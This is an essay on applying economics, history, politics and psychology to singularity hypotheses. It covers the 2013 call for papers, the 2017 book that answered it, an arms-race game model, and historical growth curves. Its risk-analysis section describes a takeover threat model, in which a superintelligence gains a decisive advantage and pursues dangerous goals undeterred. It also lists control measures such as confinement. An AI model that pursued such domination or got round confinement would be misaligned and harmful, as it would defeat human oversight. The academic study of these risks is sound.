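# Applying the social sciences to singularity hypotheses: economics, business, history, sociology, politics and psychology

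## The 2013 call and the hypotheses it asked people to test

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which accelerating technological progress produces minds far more capable than present human ones. Its best-known proponents expect it by about the middle of this century. On 18 May 2013, Eden, Callaghan and Miller (2013) invited essays for a second volume on the subject in *Call for Contributions, The Technological Singularity*. They wrote that, besides the tools of science and engineering, they would particularly welcome essays applying "economic, business, historical, social, political and psychological theories" to the first volume's hypotheses.

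Amnon Eden and Vic Callaghan were computer scientists at the University of Essex, and James Miller was an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts. They wanted 7,500-word essays for scientifically literate non-specialists on plausible routes to a singularity and what it would do to humankind. They hoped to publish at the end of 2014, but the book came out in 2017.

The phrase "particularly welcome" invited people to add to work that already existed. Miller himself had written an essay for the first volume on the economic incentives of a business that might bring about a singularity, and the economist Robin Hanson had written a reply to it.

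### Two scenarios and two marks

That first volume was *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which Eden edited with the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The title is plural because "singularity" refers to two different hypotheses.

One hypothesis is that computing will improve until someone builds a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. The mechanism usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and each generation would arrive sooner than the last.

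In the other story, the outcome is posthumans, who would succeed present humans and have mental or bodily capacities far beyond ours. Some authors expect them to come from drugs, genetics and other biological enhancement, and others from brain emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain detailed enough to behave as that person would.

Writers often confuse the machine scenario with the posthuman one. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, complains that the popular press does this constantly, although accounts of the machine scenario are often dystopian and accounts of the posthuman one usually utopian. The confusion also matters to social scientists because the two scenarios depend on different people's decisions. A few laboratories, their investors and some governments could determine whether anyone builds a superintelligence. The spread of biological enhancement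 would depend on millions of patients and parents, and on the regulators who control their access to clinics. A theory of investment is therefore much more useful for studying the laboratories than the parents.

According to the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, the scenarios share two features, acceleration and discontinuity. The editors used these as a working test of whether a manuscript was about a singularity.

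Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing pace. Authors disagree about which quantity: the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses computations per second per dollar, Hanson and Miller use economic growth rates, and the physicist Eric Chaisson uses the flow of energy through a system relative to its mass. Discontinuity means a break in human history, which might take a few hours in some accounts and decades in others. The word "singularity" here comes more from black holes than from mathematics, and some authors use the same metaphor to make the stronger claim that nobody can foresee anything beyond the break.

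The test does exclude some people, such as Chaisson. He accepts that complexity has grown ever faster since the Big Bang, and even that machines may surpass us, but he sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones in cosmic history. He therefore accepts acceleration without discontinuity, and the editors placed his essay among the sceptics.

Four years later Eden added superintelligence as a third feature, explaining that the 2012 definition had left it out because it was implied. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad returns to the 2012 definition and makes it more precise. He defines a singularity hypothesis by a specific quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Requiring a specific quantity is an improvement, because nobody can check whether "progress" in general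 is accelerating.

### The Argument from Acceleration

The editors of the 2012 book reconstructed the main argument for a singularity from the writings of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others who extrapolate trends in computing and economics. They called it the Argument from Acceleration. The labels in italics, which are not the editors' own, mark where the argument depends on engineering and where it depends on human behaviour.

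1. The history of technology shows that progress has long been accelerating. *(A historical record, partly of what engineers achieved and partly of what people paid for and used.)*
2. There are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last at least several more decades. *(Engineering and behaviour.)*
3. If it lasts, technology will become so powerful that it radically transforms our bodies, minds, societies and economies. *(Engineering, mostly, for bodies and minds; behaviour for societies and economies.)*
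4. A disruptive transformation of this kind is therefore likely. *(The conclusion.)*

The conclusion follows from two claims, that acceleration will continue and that continued acceleration would bring a radical transformation. The historical record matters less than it seems to, because it is evidence only for the first claim. Both claims also have to be quite probable for the conclusion to be likely. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to the acceleration continuing, and a 70 per cent chance to a radical transformation if it does, reaches 49 per cent by this route, just short of "likely".

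Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on physics, such as how much smaller and cheaper the parts of a computer can get. It also depends on whether firms keep paying for research as it grows more expensive, whether enough trained people exist to do it, and whether governments allow it. Even Kurzweil's favourite measure includes a dollar amount, so every point on his curve reflects a market price as well as a technical achievement. Some critics reject the singularity for other reasons, such as seeing it as a religious idea, but those who attack the premises of this argument mostly dispute that the acceleration will continue. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for instance, holds that technologies follow S-shaped curves, which look exponential for a while and then level off.

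The claim about transformation depends even more on behaviour. A machine that can do an accountant's job doesn't change the economy until employers buy it and reorganise their offices around it, and an enhancement doesn't change the bodies of patients who refuse it.

Someone can believe in an intelligence explosion without accepting any of these claims about historical trends. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers develops Good's reasoning into an argument that doesn't depend on them. He argues that human-level machines will come, machines above human level will follow soon after, and machines far above it soon after that. But he qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Disinclination means that anyone able to build a more intelligent successor prefers not to, and active prevention means that someone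 stops them. His argument therefore also depends on human behaviour, which a philosopher can reasonably set aside but a political scientist would want to examine first.

### What Eden and his co-editors had asked before

Eden had been soliciting papers on the singularity since 2009, when he organised a track at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona. He ran it again in Munich the next year. He posted the call for Munich on 1 April 2010 (Eden 2010, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*), and Peterson shared it with readers of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies (Peterson, *Technological singularity and acceleration studies*). The call invited work from "philosophical, computational, mathematical, scientific and ethical standpoints". The suggested topics included the evidence for acceleration, the record of past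 forecasts, the nature of an intelligence explosion, and safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match humans across nearly all kinds of mental work. Unlike the 2013 call, with its six kinds of theory, the list named no social science.

When Shulman copied the call to the discussion forum LessWrong in *Singularity call for papers*, one commenter pointed out that it left out economics and politics, though any realistic prediction would need both. The reply was that such papers would be very interesting, but that a conference on computing and philosophy restricted the themes, which seems a sufficient explanation. The call for Barcelona, preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, had listed the impact of acceleration on science and society by 2050 among its topics. Eden recalls that participants in the two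 conference tracks tested scenarios of an AI arms race by comparing them with the Cold War.

For the 2012 book the editors still asked for "scientific and philosophical analysis", in the words of Eden, Søraker and Moor, in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, but they invited economists along with computer scientists, physicists, philosophers and biologists. They put fifteen questions to their authors. Three of them bear directly on the social sciences:

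- What evidence, for example from the history of technology or from economic theories, suggests that some form of singularity will arrive by 2050?
- What, if anything, is accelerating, and which metrics support the idea that progress is?
- What might a singularity do to society, for example to politics, economics, warfare, culture and religion?

The question about metrics is difficult because "accelerating" has a weak sense and a strong one. An economy that doubles every fifteen years accelerates in the weak sense, because it adds more output in each period than in the one before, even though its growth rate stays constant. An economy accelerates in the strong sense if each doubling takes, say, half as long as the last: fifteen years, then seven and a half, then three and three quarters. Those doubling times add up to only thirty years, so in theory output would be infinite by then. No real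 economy could do that, so the pattern would have to break by a particular date, which steady doubling does not imply. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler claimed in 1970 that output in advanced societies doubled every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. Only the claim about shrinking doubling times is evidence of acceleration in the strong sense.

The question about society has a different limitation. The editors' wording presents politics and economics as things that a singularity would affect, but omits that they might also determine whether one happens. The editors do recognise this at the end of their introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, where they remark that people have often confounded predictions by reacting to them, and ask how the public and political elites would respond if ideas about a singularity spread. A forecast that changes the behaviour it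 is about, and so helps to bring about or prevent what it predicts, is called a reflexive forecast.

Hanson had made the bluntest case for more social science. In *The Economics of Science Fiction* he says that futurists often combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions", while professional economists almost completely ignore the longer-term implications of specific technologies they can already envisage. He calls the ground between them an unfilled niche. The 2013 call can plausibly be read as an attempt to recruit people to fill it.

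### What applying a theory involves

The three editors did not spell out what it means to apply a theory to a hypothesis about the future. Mentioning game theory in a paragraph about AI would hardly count. A more demanding version has four steps:

1. Find the behaviour that the claim assumes: who has to do what for it to come true.
2. Choose a theory that researchers have tested on behaviour of that kind.
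3. State the conditions under which the theory holds, and ask whether the scenario meets them.
4. Derive a result that evidence could contradict.

A common claim is that whoever can build a superintelligence will build it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a well-known version in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country that forbids such advances merely ensures that "someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if all governments understood the threat and were terrified of it.

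Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma when rivals would all be better off if none of them built the machine, but they build it anyway. Experimenters have run such games in laboratories for decades. As an illustration, two states might each get 3 per year if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each state does better by building, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both build, as Vinge concluded, and each ends up with 1.

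This changes if the rivals face each other year after year. Suppose each state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and holds back until it catches the other building, after which it builds for good. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating whenever *d* is one half or more, which doesn't require very much patience. Secrecy raises that threshold. If a state can cheat undetected for *k* years, *d* to the power *k* must be at least one half, so five years of secrecy raise the required *d* to about 0.87.

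So the two sides can escape the dilemma only if each can detect a violation fairly soon and still punish it afterwards. Superintelligence may well make punishment impossible. If the first state to build it by cheating gains a lead that nobody can reverse, that state collects 5 every year, and no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

The payoffs are also open to question, and Vinge's deadly fear is in tension with his argument. A government that expects the machine to endanger its builder as well as others might value building alone at 2 instead of 5. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to it, so it would want to build only if it expected the other side to build. Restraint and a race are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the two governments believe about each other.

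The theory predicts that rivals will tend to break a ban where secret work can go on for years or where a lead is irreversible, and will more often keep one where inspectors can catch violations early. A series of bans that held without any means of detection, or that collapsed despite good inspection, would count against it.

The slogan is false if taken literally, because Germany and Japan have long had the industry and expertise to make nuclear weapons and have not made them. These cases don't refute Vinge's own version, which requires only one builder, since several states did build the bomb. A counterexample to his version would be a technology of great competitive value that every capable party refrained from building for decades.

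Testing the claim also requires a date, because "if it can happen, it will" is compatible with any record so far. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But if 2030 passes without it, that will count against his claim about human competitiveness only with separate evidence that somebody could have built it by then.

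## How the call was answered

The second volume, *The Technological Singularity*, came out in May 2017 with its subtitle changed from "A Pragmatic Perspective" to "Managing the Journey". Eden was no longer an editor. Callaghan, Miller and Roman Yampolskiy edited it with Stuart Armstrong, who worked on decision theory and AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, so Miller was the only social scientist of the four.

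The new subtitle goes with a different question. The publisher describes the finished book as an account of the risks and of what society and technologists can do about them, rather than as a test of hypotheses. That is a reasonable subject, but an author writing about how to manage the journey to a singularity will tend to assume that a singularity is coming.

The timetable probably limited who could answer the call. Eden and colleagues gave people four weeks to send an abstract and eleven more to finish the essay. A historian who had never thought about the singularity could hardly do original research in that time, but someone who already had a suitable paper could adapt it. Much of the book has also appeared elsewhere. Chapters 2 and 3, a long survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, are a version of a 2015 journal article. Chapter 14 collects blog posts, and the appendix reprints Vinge's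 1993 essay.

### Which theories got a chapter

Sorted by main theory or method, the fourteen chapters look like this:

| Main theory or method | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Social and economic theory of innovation | 4 (change agencies) |
| Psychology, broadly understood | 11 (emotion), 12 (psychoanalysis) |
| Law | 10 (patents and copyright) |
| Risk and decision analysis | 6 (the research process) |
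| Computer science and logic | 5 (aligning machines with human interests), 7 (diminishing returns in self-improvement) |
| Natural science and philosophy of science | 8 (energy and complexity), 9 (computer simulation) |
| Introduction, survey or comment | 1, 2, 3, 13, 14 |

Chapter 4 covers economic, business and social theory together. Two chapters cover psychology, though neither is experimental psychology. Chapter 7 applies the economist's term "diminishing returns" to software that improves itself, so it is about the software rather than the people who pay for research.

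Neither historical nor political theory has its own chapter. The lack of history is odd, because the Argument from Acceleration starts from a claim about the history of technology. Other chapters discuss politics, but mostly by listing things governments might do, such as regulating research or signing treaties. A political theory would have to predict which of these actions governments are likely to take.

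The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy takes up about 75 of the book's roughly 260 pages, about as much space as the five chapters closest to the request combined.

### Change agencies

Chapter 4 comes closest to what the call described. In *How Change Agencies Can Affect Our Path Towards a Singularity*, Zheng and Akhmad (2017) study the groups whose decisions steer a technology, including researchers, entrepreneurs and governments. They argue that the interactions of these "change agencies" will determine whether the path leads to a singularity or to an "anti-singularity event". In their view, understanding these groups' motives gives society a way to control the outcome and use it for social and economic benefit.

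The claim that interactions between groups determine the path is a useful correction to forecasts that extend a curve without considering whether anyone will fund further progress. But the claim is compatible with every possible path. A prediction requires specifying what each group wants and what happens when they disagree. Suppose a government wants a delay, investors want a product within three years, and researchers can move abroad. The delay should then hold only if moving is difficult or if other countries impose one too. Past cases could test this. For instance, one could count how many scientists left the United States after it restricted federal money for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and how much private or foreign money replaced the grants.

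The claim that understanding leads to control is even weaker. Economists have understood since the 1950s why fishing fleets overfish waters that nobody owns, but the fleets continued to do so for decades.

### Patents

Law wasn't among the six kinds of theory in the call, but patents are economic instruments as well as legal ones. In *Can the Singularity Be Patented?*, Koepsell (2017) argues that current intellectual property law may slow the technologies that would lead to a singularity. His example is the patent thicket, a set of overlapping patents, like those on smartphones, that forces a manufacturer to get permission from many owners to sell one product.

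The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838 why many owners can be worse than one. Suppose demand for a product falls in a straight line as the total licence fee rises, and licensing costs the owners nothing. A single owner earns most by setting a fee at which half of the potential users buy. If *n* owners each set a fee separately, ignoring the sales that the others lose, only 1/(*n* + 1) of the potential users buy, or a tenth with nine owners.

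The theory gives a specific reason why acceleration might stall, and it also suggests a remedy. If the nine owners pool their patents and charge one fee, sales return to a half. Owners of video-compression patents did this in the 1990s. Firms can also ignore each other's patents. Google holds one on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and its rivals have built on that design anyway. Patent thickets therefore seem to hinder AI development, but so far only slightly.

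Koepsell also raises questions about the time after a singularity that the chapter cannot answer. He asks whether artificial intelligences would compete with people for rights in what they create, and whether law or morality would forbid anyone to own the technology that makes such a mind work. The cases he cites include *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium. Unlike a bacterium, a mind might have interests that a patent could violate, and existing doctrine was not written for that case.

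Koepsell had made his main argument before the call, in his 2011 book *Innovation and Nanotechnology: Converging Technologies and the End of Intellectual Property*.

### Psychoanalysis and emotion

*A Psychoanalytic Approach to the Singularity* (Clarke, 2017) starts from the idea that people have unconscious motives. Clarke argues that no one can escape illness, bad luck and above all death, and that people compensate by imagining that their wishes might come true, for their children if not for themselves. He thinks the singularity is a fantasy of this kind, since writers most often present it as a way to overcome death. He cites Kurzweil's hope of "resurrecting" his dead father in virtual form. The paper's subtitle, "Why We Cannot Do Without Auxiliary Constructions", uses a phrase that Freud took from the novelist Theodor Fontane to describe the consolations that make life bearable.

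Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. Kurzweil may miss his father and still be right about computing. Clarke's account also fits some believers better than others, since an investor in a chip company can expect a singularity without hoping to live for ever.

If the wish to escape death drives the forecasts, people should tend to expect the singularity shortly before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in a 2012 study of past AI predictions and did not find it. Their result counts against a simple version of the theory, but perhaps not against Clarke's, because people hoping on behalf of their children would predict later dates. Since Clarke's version allows both early and late dates, it is hard to test using predicted dates.

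Clarke goes further and calls the singularity, as its advocates are developing it, a direct threat to human flourishing, because they dismiss the emotional side of life. To support this, he needs to show how a theory's faults could harm people who have never heard of it. Perhaps designers who think little of emotional life will build products that damage it. Researchers could study that claim with ordinary methods, without referring to the unconscious.

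Jordi Vallverdú, a philosopher in Barcelona who had been a commentator in the 2012 volume, wrote "The Emotional Nature of Post-Cognitive Singularities" for the second book. Much of his other work treats emotion as part of thinking rather than interference with it. The best-known evidence for this kind of view comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to the front of the brain did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. If every capable mind needs something like emotion, a forecast based on computing power alone is incomplete.

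But the patients were people, whose brains evolved to use emotion in making choices. Their cases provide little evidence about machines that choose differently, such as chess programs that score millions of positions. Chapter 11 turns a theory about people into a theory about machine design, which would need evidence from machines.

### Risk analysis

*Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) has the most developed method. Barrett and Baum study the people who might build a superintelligence rather than the machine itself, because the development process resembles research on other risky technologies. Barrett had used similar techniques for synthetic biology.

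Their main tool is a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their simple version, a catastrophe happens only if four things are all true:

- superintelligence is physically possible;
- someone builds it, either directly or by building a lesser machine that improves itself;
- it gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world;
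- its actions are unsafe, meaning that its goals are dangerous and nothing deters it from pursuing them.

Barrett and Baum leave the probabilities blank, but invented ones show how the tree works. Suppose the chance that superintelligence is possible is 0.8, that someone then builds it 0.5, that it gains the advantage 0.5, that its goals are dangerous 0.5 and that nothing deters it 0.8. Multiplying these gives 8 per cent. Halving any one of the five lowers the result to 4 per cent, so the tree alone doesn't show which to work on. Barrett and Baum therefore also compare the expense and other drawbacks of each option. A worldwide ban might cut the risk greatly, but it would be expensive to enforce and would give up the benefits of the technology. They suggest that safety research could be more cost-effective, depending on the details.

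The multiplication assumes that a policy changes one number and leaves the rest alone, but people usually react in ways that change the others too. Suppose a ban halves the chance that anyone builds the machine but drives the remaining projects into hiding, where they take less care, and the chance of dangerous goals rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The total is now 6 per cent, and the ban has achieved only half the reduction it seemed to. Barrett and Baum warn that regulation could leave risky work going on in unregulated places, and that covert attacks on projects would give others a reason to avoid detection. Estimating the size of such reactions is a job for economists and political scientists, but the tree puts most of their subject in one box, "someone builds it".

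The method relies on expert judgement for its numbers, since nobody has data on superintelligence. Barrett and Baum propose asking AI specialists which steps lead to the technology, and asking forecasting specialists how long such steps usually take. One standard way to combine opinions is to treat each expert's view as a number of successes in a number of imaginary trials, then add up the successes and the trials. If one expert's view amounts to 1 success in 10 trials and another's to 27 in 30, the total is 28 in 40, or 70 per cent, which neither expert believes. Barrett and Baum therefore advise keeping opinions separate when experts disagree about fundamentals, as they usually do on this subject.

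The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Barrett and Baum founded, presented a companion model that links particular interventions to parts of such a tree. The interventions include a culture of safety among researchers, confining the machine, and using some AIs to stop others from taking over. This model too needs someone to supply the probabilities before it can estimate how effective each intervention would be. Engineers have used the method for decades, so it is not a metaphor, but it only organises existing evidence.

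G. R. Mayforth, who reviewed *The Technological Singularity* for *Computing Reviews* in May 2018, praised its "wealth of information" and its hundreds of references, and thought the editors had presented all sides of the issue. That last judgment may be fair for a reader in computing, but the book omits a side that a political scientist would have looked for.

### Was social science missing before 2013?

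Economic work on the singularity dates back to at least 1994, when Hanson wrote about an economy of brain emulations. By 2001 he had a growth model that included machine intelligence. His 2008 article "Economics of the Singularity", in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, brought the subject to a wide technical readership. Miller published a book, *Singularity Rising*, in 2012, the same year as his chapter on the incentives of firms.

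Some of the other gaps were smaller than the call implies. Barrett and Baum cite a 2009 conference paper by Carl Shulman and Armstrong on arms control and intelligence explosions, a 2010 law review article by John McGinnis on government support for safe AI, and a 2004 book by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued preventing human extinction at $600 trillion. On the posthuman side, *Progressive Convergence*, by Bainbridge and Roco, introduced a mid-2000s volume on the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The volume includes chapters by James Hughes on the politics of human enhancement and by Bruce Tonn on how social science and new technologies develop together.

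The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of Eden's 2009 conference call also lists a historical analysis of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" and offers authors a chance to appear in a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

When the first volume came out in 2012, that journal's editor, Harold Linstone, complained only that it neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject. He named a paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near and how they will disrupt human history. A call for new essays would not by itself have fixed that omission.

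Linstone's review is one of many on the editors' blog for *Singularity Hypotheses*, most of them endorsements. The sociologist Ted Goertzel, whose son Ben co-wrote one of the book's chapters, called it a significant advance and found its sceptics most convincing on timing. Koepsell praised it four days after the call went out and later wrote for the sequel. The computer scientist Terry Winograd was less enthusiastic. He found the arguments for and against less interesting than the fact that many serious people care about the topic. That interest is a subject for sociology, but no chapter of the 2017 book is mainly about it.

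The most searching comments came from outside, in a review of *Singularity Hypotheses* on the blog Bayesian Investor in August 2013. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had claimed that slow experiments would not hold back an intelligence explosion. They argued that companies complain about a shortage of researchers, not about the slowness of nature, and that it would be a strange coincidence if both limits applied at once. The blogger replied that good management would produce this coincidence. A well-run firm spends money on researchers or faster experiments, whichever brings the larger gain, until extra spending on either brings the same gain. Both then limit the firm, so a sudden supply of brilliant researchers would leave it waiting for its experiments. This short argument uses first-year economics to do what the 2013 call asked for.

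Miller had feared that small investors would influence a company developing AGI. The same reviewer doubted this because such investors could seldom tell an AGI project from an ordinary software project.

Before 2013, few historians, sociologists or political scientists had tested the hypotheses with the methods of their own fields, and the 2017 book included little such work.

### Later requests

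Goertzel and Goertzel, the same father and son, made a similar appeal when they invited chapters for *The End of the Beginning* (2015). They asked contributors to set aside very mature technologies and write about the gradual effects on society and the economy along the way. The restriction was sensible because theories of wages or regulation apply best to a world that still has workers and regulators.

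In 2017 Yampolskiy again sought papers. GCRI's *Call for Papers* announced an issue of the journal *Informatica* on superintelligence that he and three others would edit. The issue was meant to be as "multidisciplinary and visionary" as possible. Two of the 23 suggested topics were about policy and government, and the others included "Neural Lace-Mediated Empathy."

Baum produced a much better political analysis the next year. In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, he asked whether companies might promote doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies promoted doubts about the harm of smoking. He thought that most of the scepticism so far was honest, but that firms would have both the motive and the means to do this. His analysis has a specific behaviour, a record of similar cases and a prediction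 that could fail, all of which the 2017 chapters lacked. The prediction has partly failed, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, unlike the tobacco executives, publicly acknowledged the danger by signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But a firm can admit a danger in public and still lobby against rules, so Baum may still be right about motives.

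The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more systematic request in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), written at the Future of Humanity Institute. He divided the work into three parts: the technical landscape (what AI can do and what inputs it needs), the politics of AI within and between states, and the institutions people would ideally want. Dafoe supplied the research questions, which the 2013 call had left to authors after naming the disciplines. He treated advanced AI as worth preparing for without first settling whether a singularity will happen.

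Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, wanted social scientists for a different purpose. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) discusses training methods that rely on human judgement. In one of these, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Whether this method favours the truth depends on how well people judge arguments about things they don't understand. Irving and Askell proposed to study this immediately, using human debaters in place of the AI systems. Eden and his co-editors had wanted theories applied to a forecast, whereas Irving and Askell wanted experiments that would help to design a system. These experiments are informative whether or not an intelligence explosion ever comes.

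*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, called on economists to take up nine "grand challenges". Some are familiar economic subjects, such as growth, innovation and the distribution of income. Others, such as who holds decision-making power, how safe the technology is and what gives people's lives meaning, overlap with politics and psychology. In 2013 economists could find such a call only in a volume on the singularity, but this one came from leading figures in their field and appeared as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, where American economists ordinarily look for new work.

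In Japan, the call has led to an attempt to establish a discipline. David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, had written in his review of the 2012 volume that a field of "singularity studies" might emerge as chemistry did from alchemy, though he thought there was still too much dissent over fundamentals. The Japan Society of Singularity Studies now uses the name. Its themes include the ethics of AI, how humans and AI can live together, and how to redesign social systems. Its stated aim is to help design a desirable future, so it is less interested than the 2013 editors were in whether the hypotheses are true.

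Psychologists have mostly asked about machines that people already use. *Frontiers in Psychology* opened a collection on emotions and AI in 2023, and its closing editorial, *Emotions and artificial intelligence* (2025), introduces fifteen contributions on subjects such as the "pseudo-intimacy" people feel with chatbots. The contributors can observe real users, which researchers studying superintelligence cannot do. The Imagining the Digital Future Center took up a wider question in a 378-page report that includes *The Essays–Chapter 7*. It asked experts of many kinds to write essays giving their opinions on how individuals and societies might embrace, resist or struggle with the changes AI brings, and which cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities they would need to cope.

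## History: whether progress has been accelerating, and what past transitions show

The Argument from Acceleration starts with the claim that progress has been accelerating. For world output over the last two thousand years, this looks right until about 1975. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long output took to double, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling after AD 0 took about 1,000 years and the next about 600. Later ones took 200, 100 and 40 years. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, but the next took 20.

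Whether this record points to a singularity depends on what kind of curve it follows. The four relevant kinds differ in what happens to the percentage growth rate as the quantity grows.

| Curve | Growth rate as the quantity rises | Doubling times | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Falls | Lengthen | Ever larger, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| Exponential | Stays the same | Equal | Ever larger, with no special date |
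| Hyperbolic | Rises | Shrink | Infinity at a finite date |
| S-curve | Falls to zero | Equal at first, then lengthen | A ceiling |

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses an equation that can describe the first three. It sets the growth rate equal to *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. Growth is additive if *B* is −1, exponential if *B* is 0 and hyperbolic if *B* is above 0. Hyperbolic growth is acceleration in the strong sense because each doubling takes less time than the last. It takes half as long when *B* is 1, and about two-thirds as long when *B* is 0.55.

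### The population curve that ends in November 2026

The best-known hyperbola in this literature is about people rather than output. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science*. Among animals that compete for a fixed supply of food, crowding slows growth. People can communicate, form coalitions and copy each other's inventions, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that more people might mean faster growth. They fitted a curve based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

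*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, when *N* becomes infinite. The formula's typical error was about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported the conclusion that technology would keep people fed but they would be "squeezed to death".

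The formula stayed close to the real population for three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, slightly below the real figures of 3.0 and 5.3 billion. The systems scientist Umpleby published a note in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Population then fell behind. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion people, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. For October 2026 it gives well over a trillion, while the real number is about 8.3 billion.

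Population stopped following the curve because of the demographic transition. When a country grows richer, deaths fall first and population grows quickly, then births fall some decades later. Women worldwide had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. One common explanation is that new technology raised the value of schooling, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Greater prosperity had led to more children throughout the period that von Foerster's data cover, but it later stopped having that effect.

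World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and has fallen since, but total population stayed close to the forecast curve for another quarter of a century. Anyone who checked only the total would have called the forecast a success long after the growth rate had stopped rising as the forecast required. People who extrapolate computing or output should therefore look at growth rates before levels.

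Von Foerster and his colleagues also wanted to prevent what they had forecast. They called for a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding families to slightly more than two children, and the world average is now close to that. Alarm about population led governments to pay for birth control, and in China to impose it. But births also fell in countries that did neither, so the forecast was at most partly reflexive.

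### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Michael Kremer gave von Foerster's idea an economic basis in 1993. He assumed that more people have more ideas, that ideas raise the number of people the land can feed, and that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence. Under these assumptions, population grows hyperbolically. He estimated *B* at 1.22 using data up to 1960.

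Kremer also found a test that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If larger populations invent more, they should have developed better technology, and by 1500 they had. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, everyone had died out. Five cases aren't many, and these places differed in more than size, but this is better evidence that population drives invention than any curve fitted to world population.

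Roodman's model adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, whose effects carry forward into later growth. He fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC and got a *B* of 0.55. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the probability under the model that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not that output will become infinite. When he let growth use up natural resources, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

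His own results also suggest that the model no longer describes the present. With data only up to 2000, the middle date was 2031; adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047. For the economy to reach infinity in 2047, it should have been growing at roughly 6 or 7 per cent a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. In the nineteenth century growth was faster than the model predicts, and in every decade since 1960 it has been slower. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-run trend.

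*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) explains both periods well. Growth accelerated while extra output produced extra people, who produced extra ideas. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer produced extra people, and income per head in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. On this view, the past acceleration is weak evidence about the future unless something else takes the place of the extra people. Recent productivity growth may not even be exponential. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) finds that across countries and periods, productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages.

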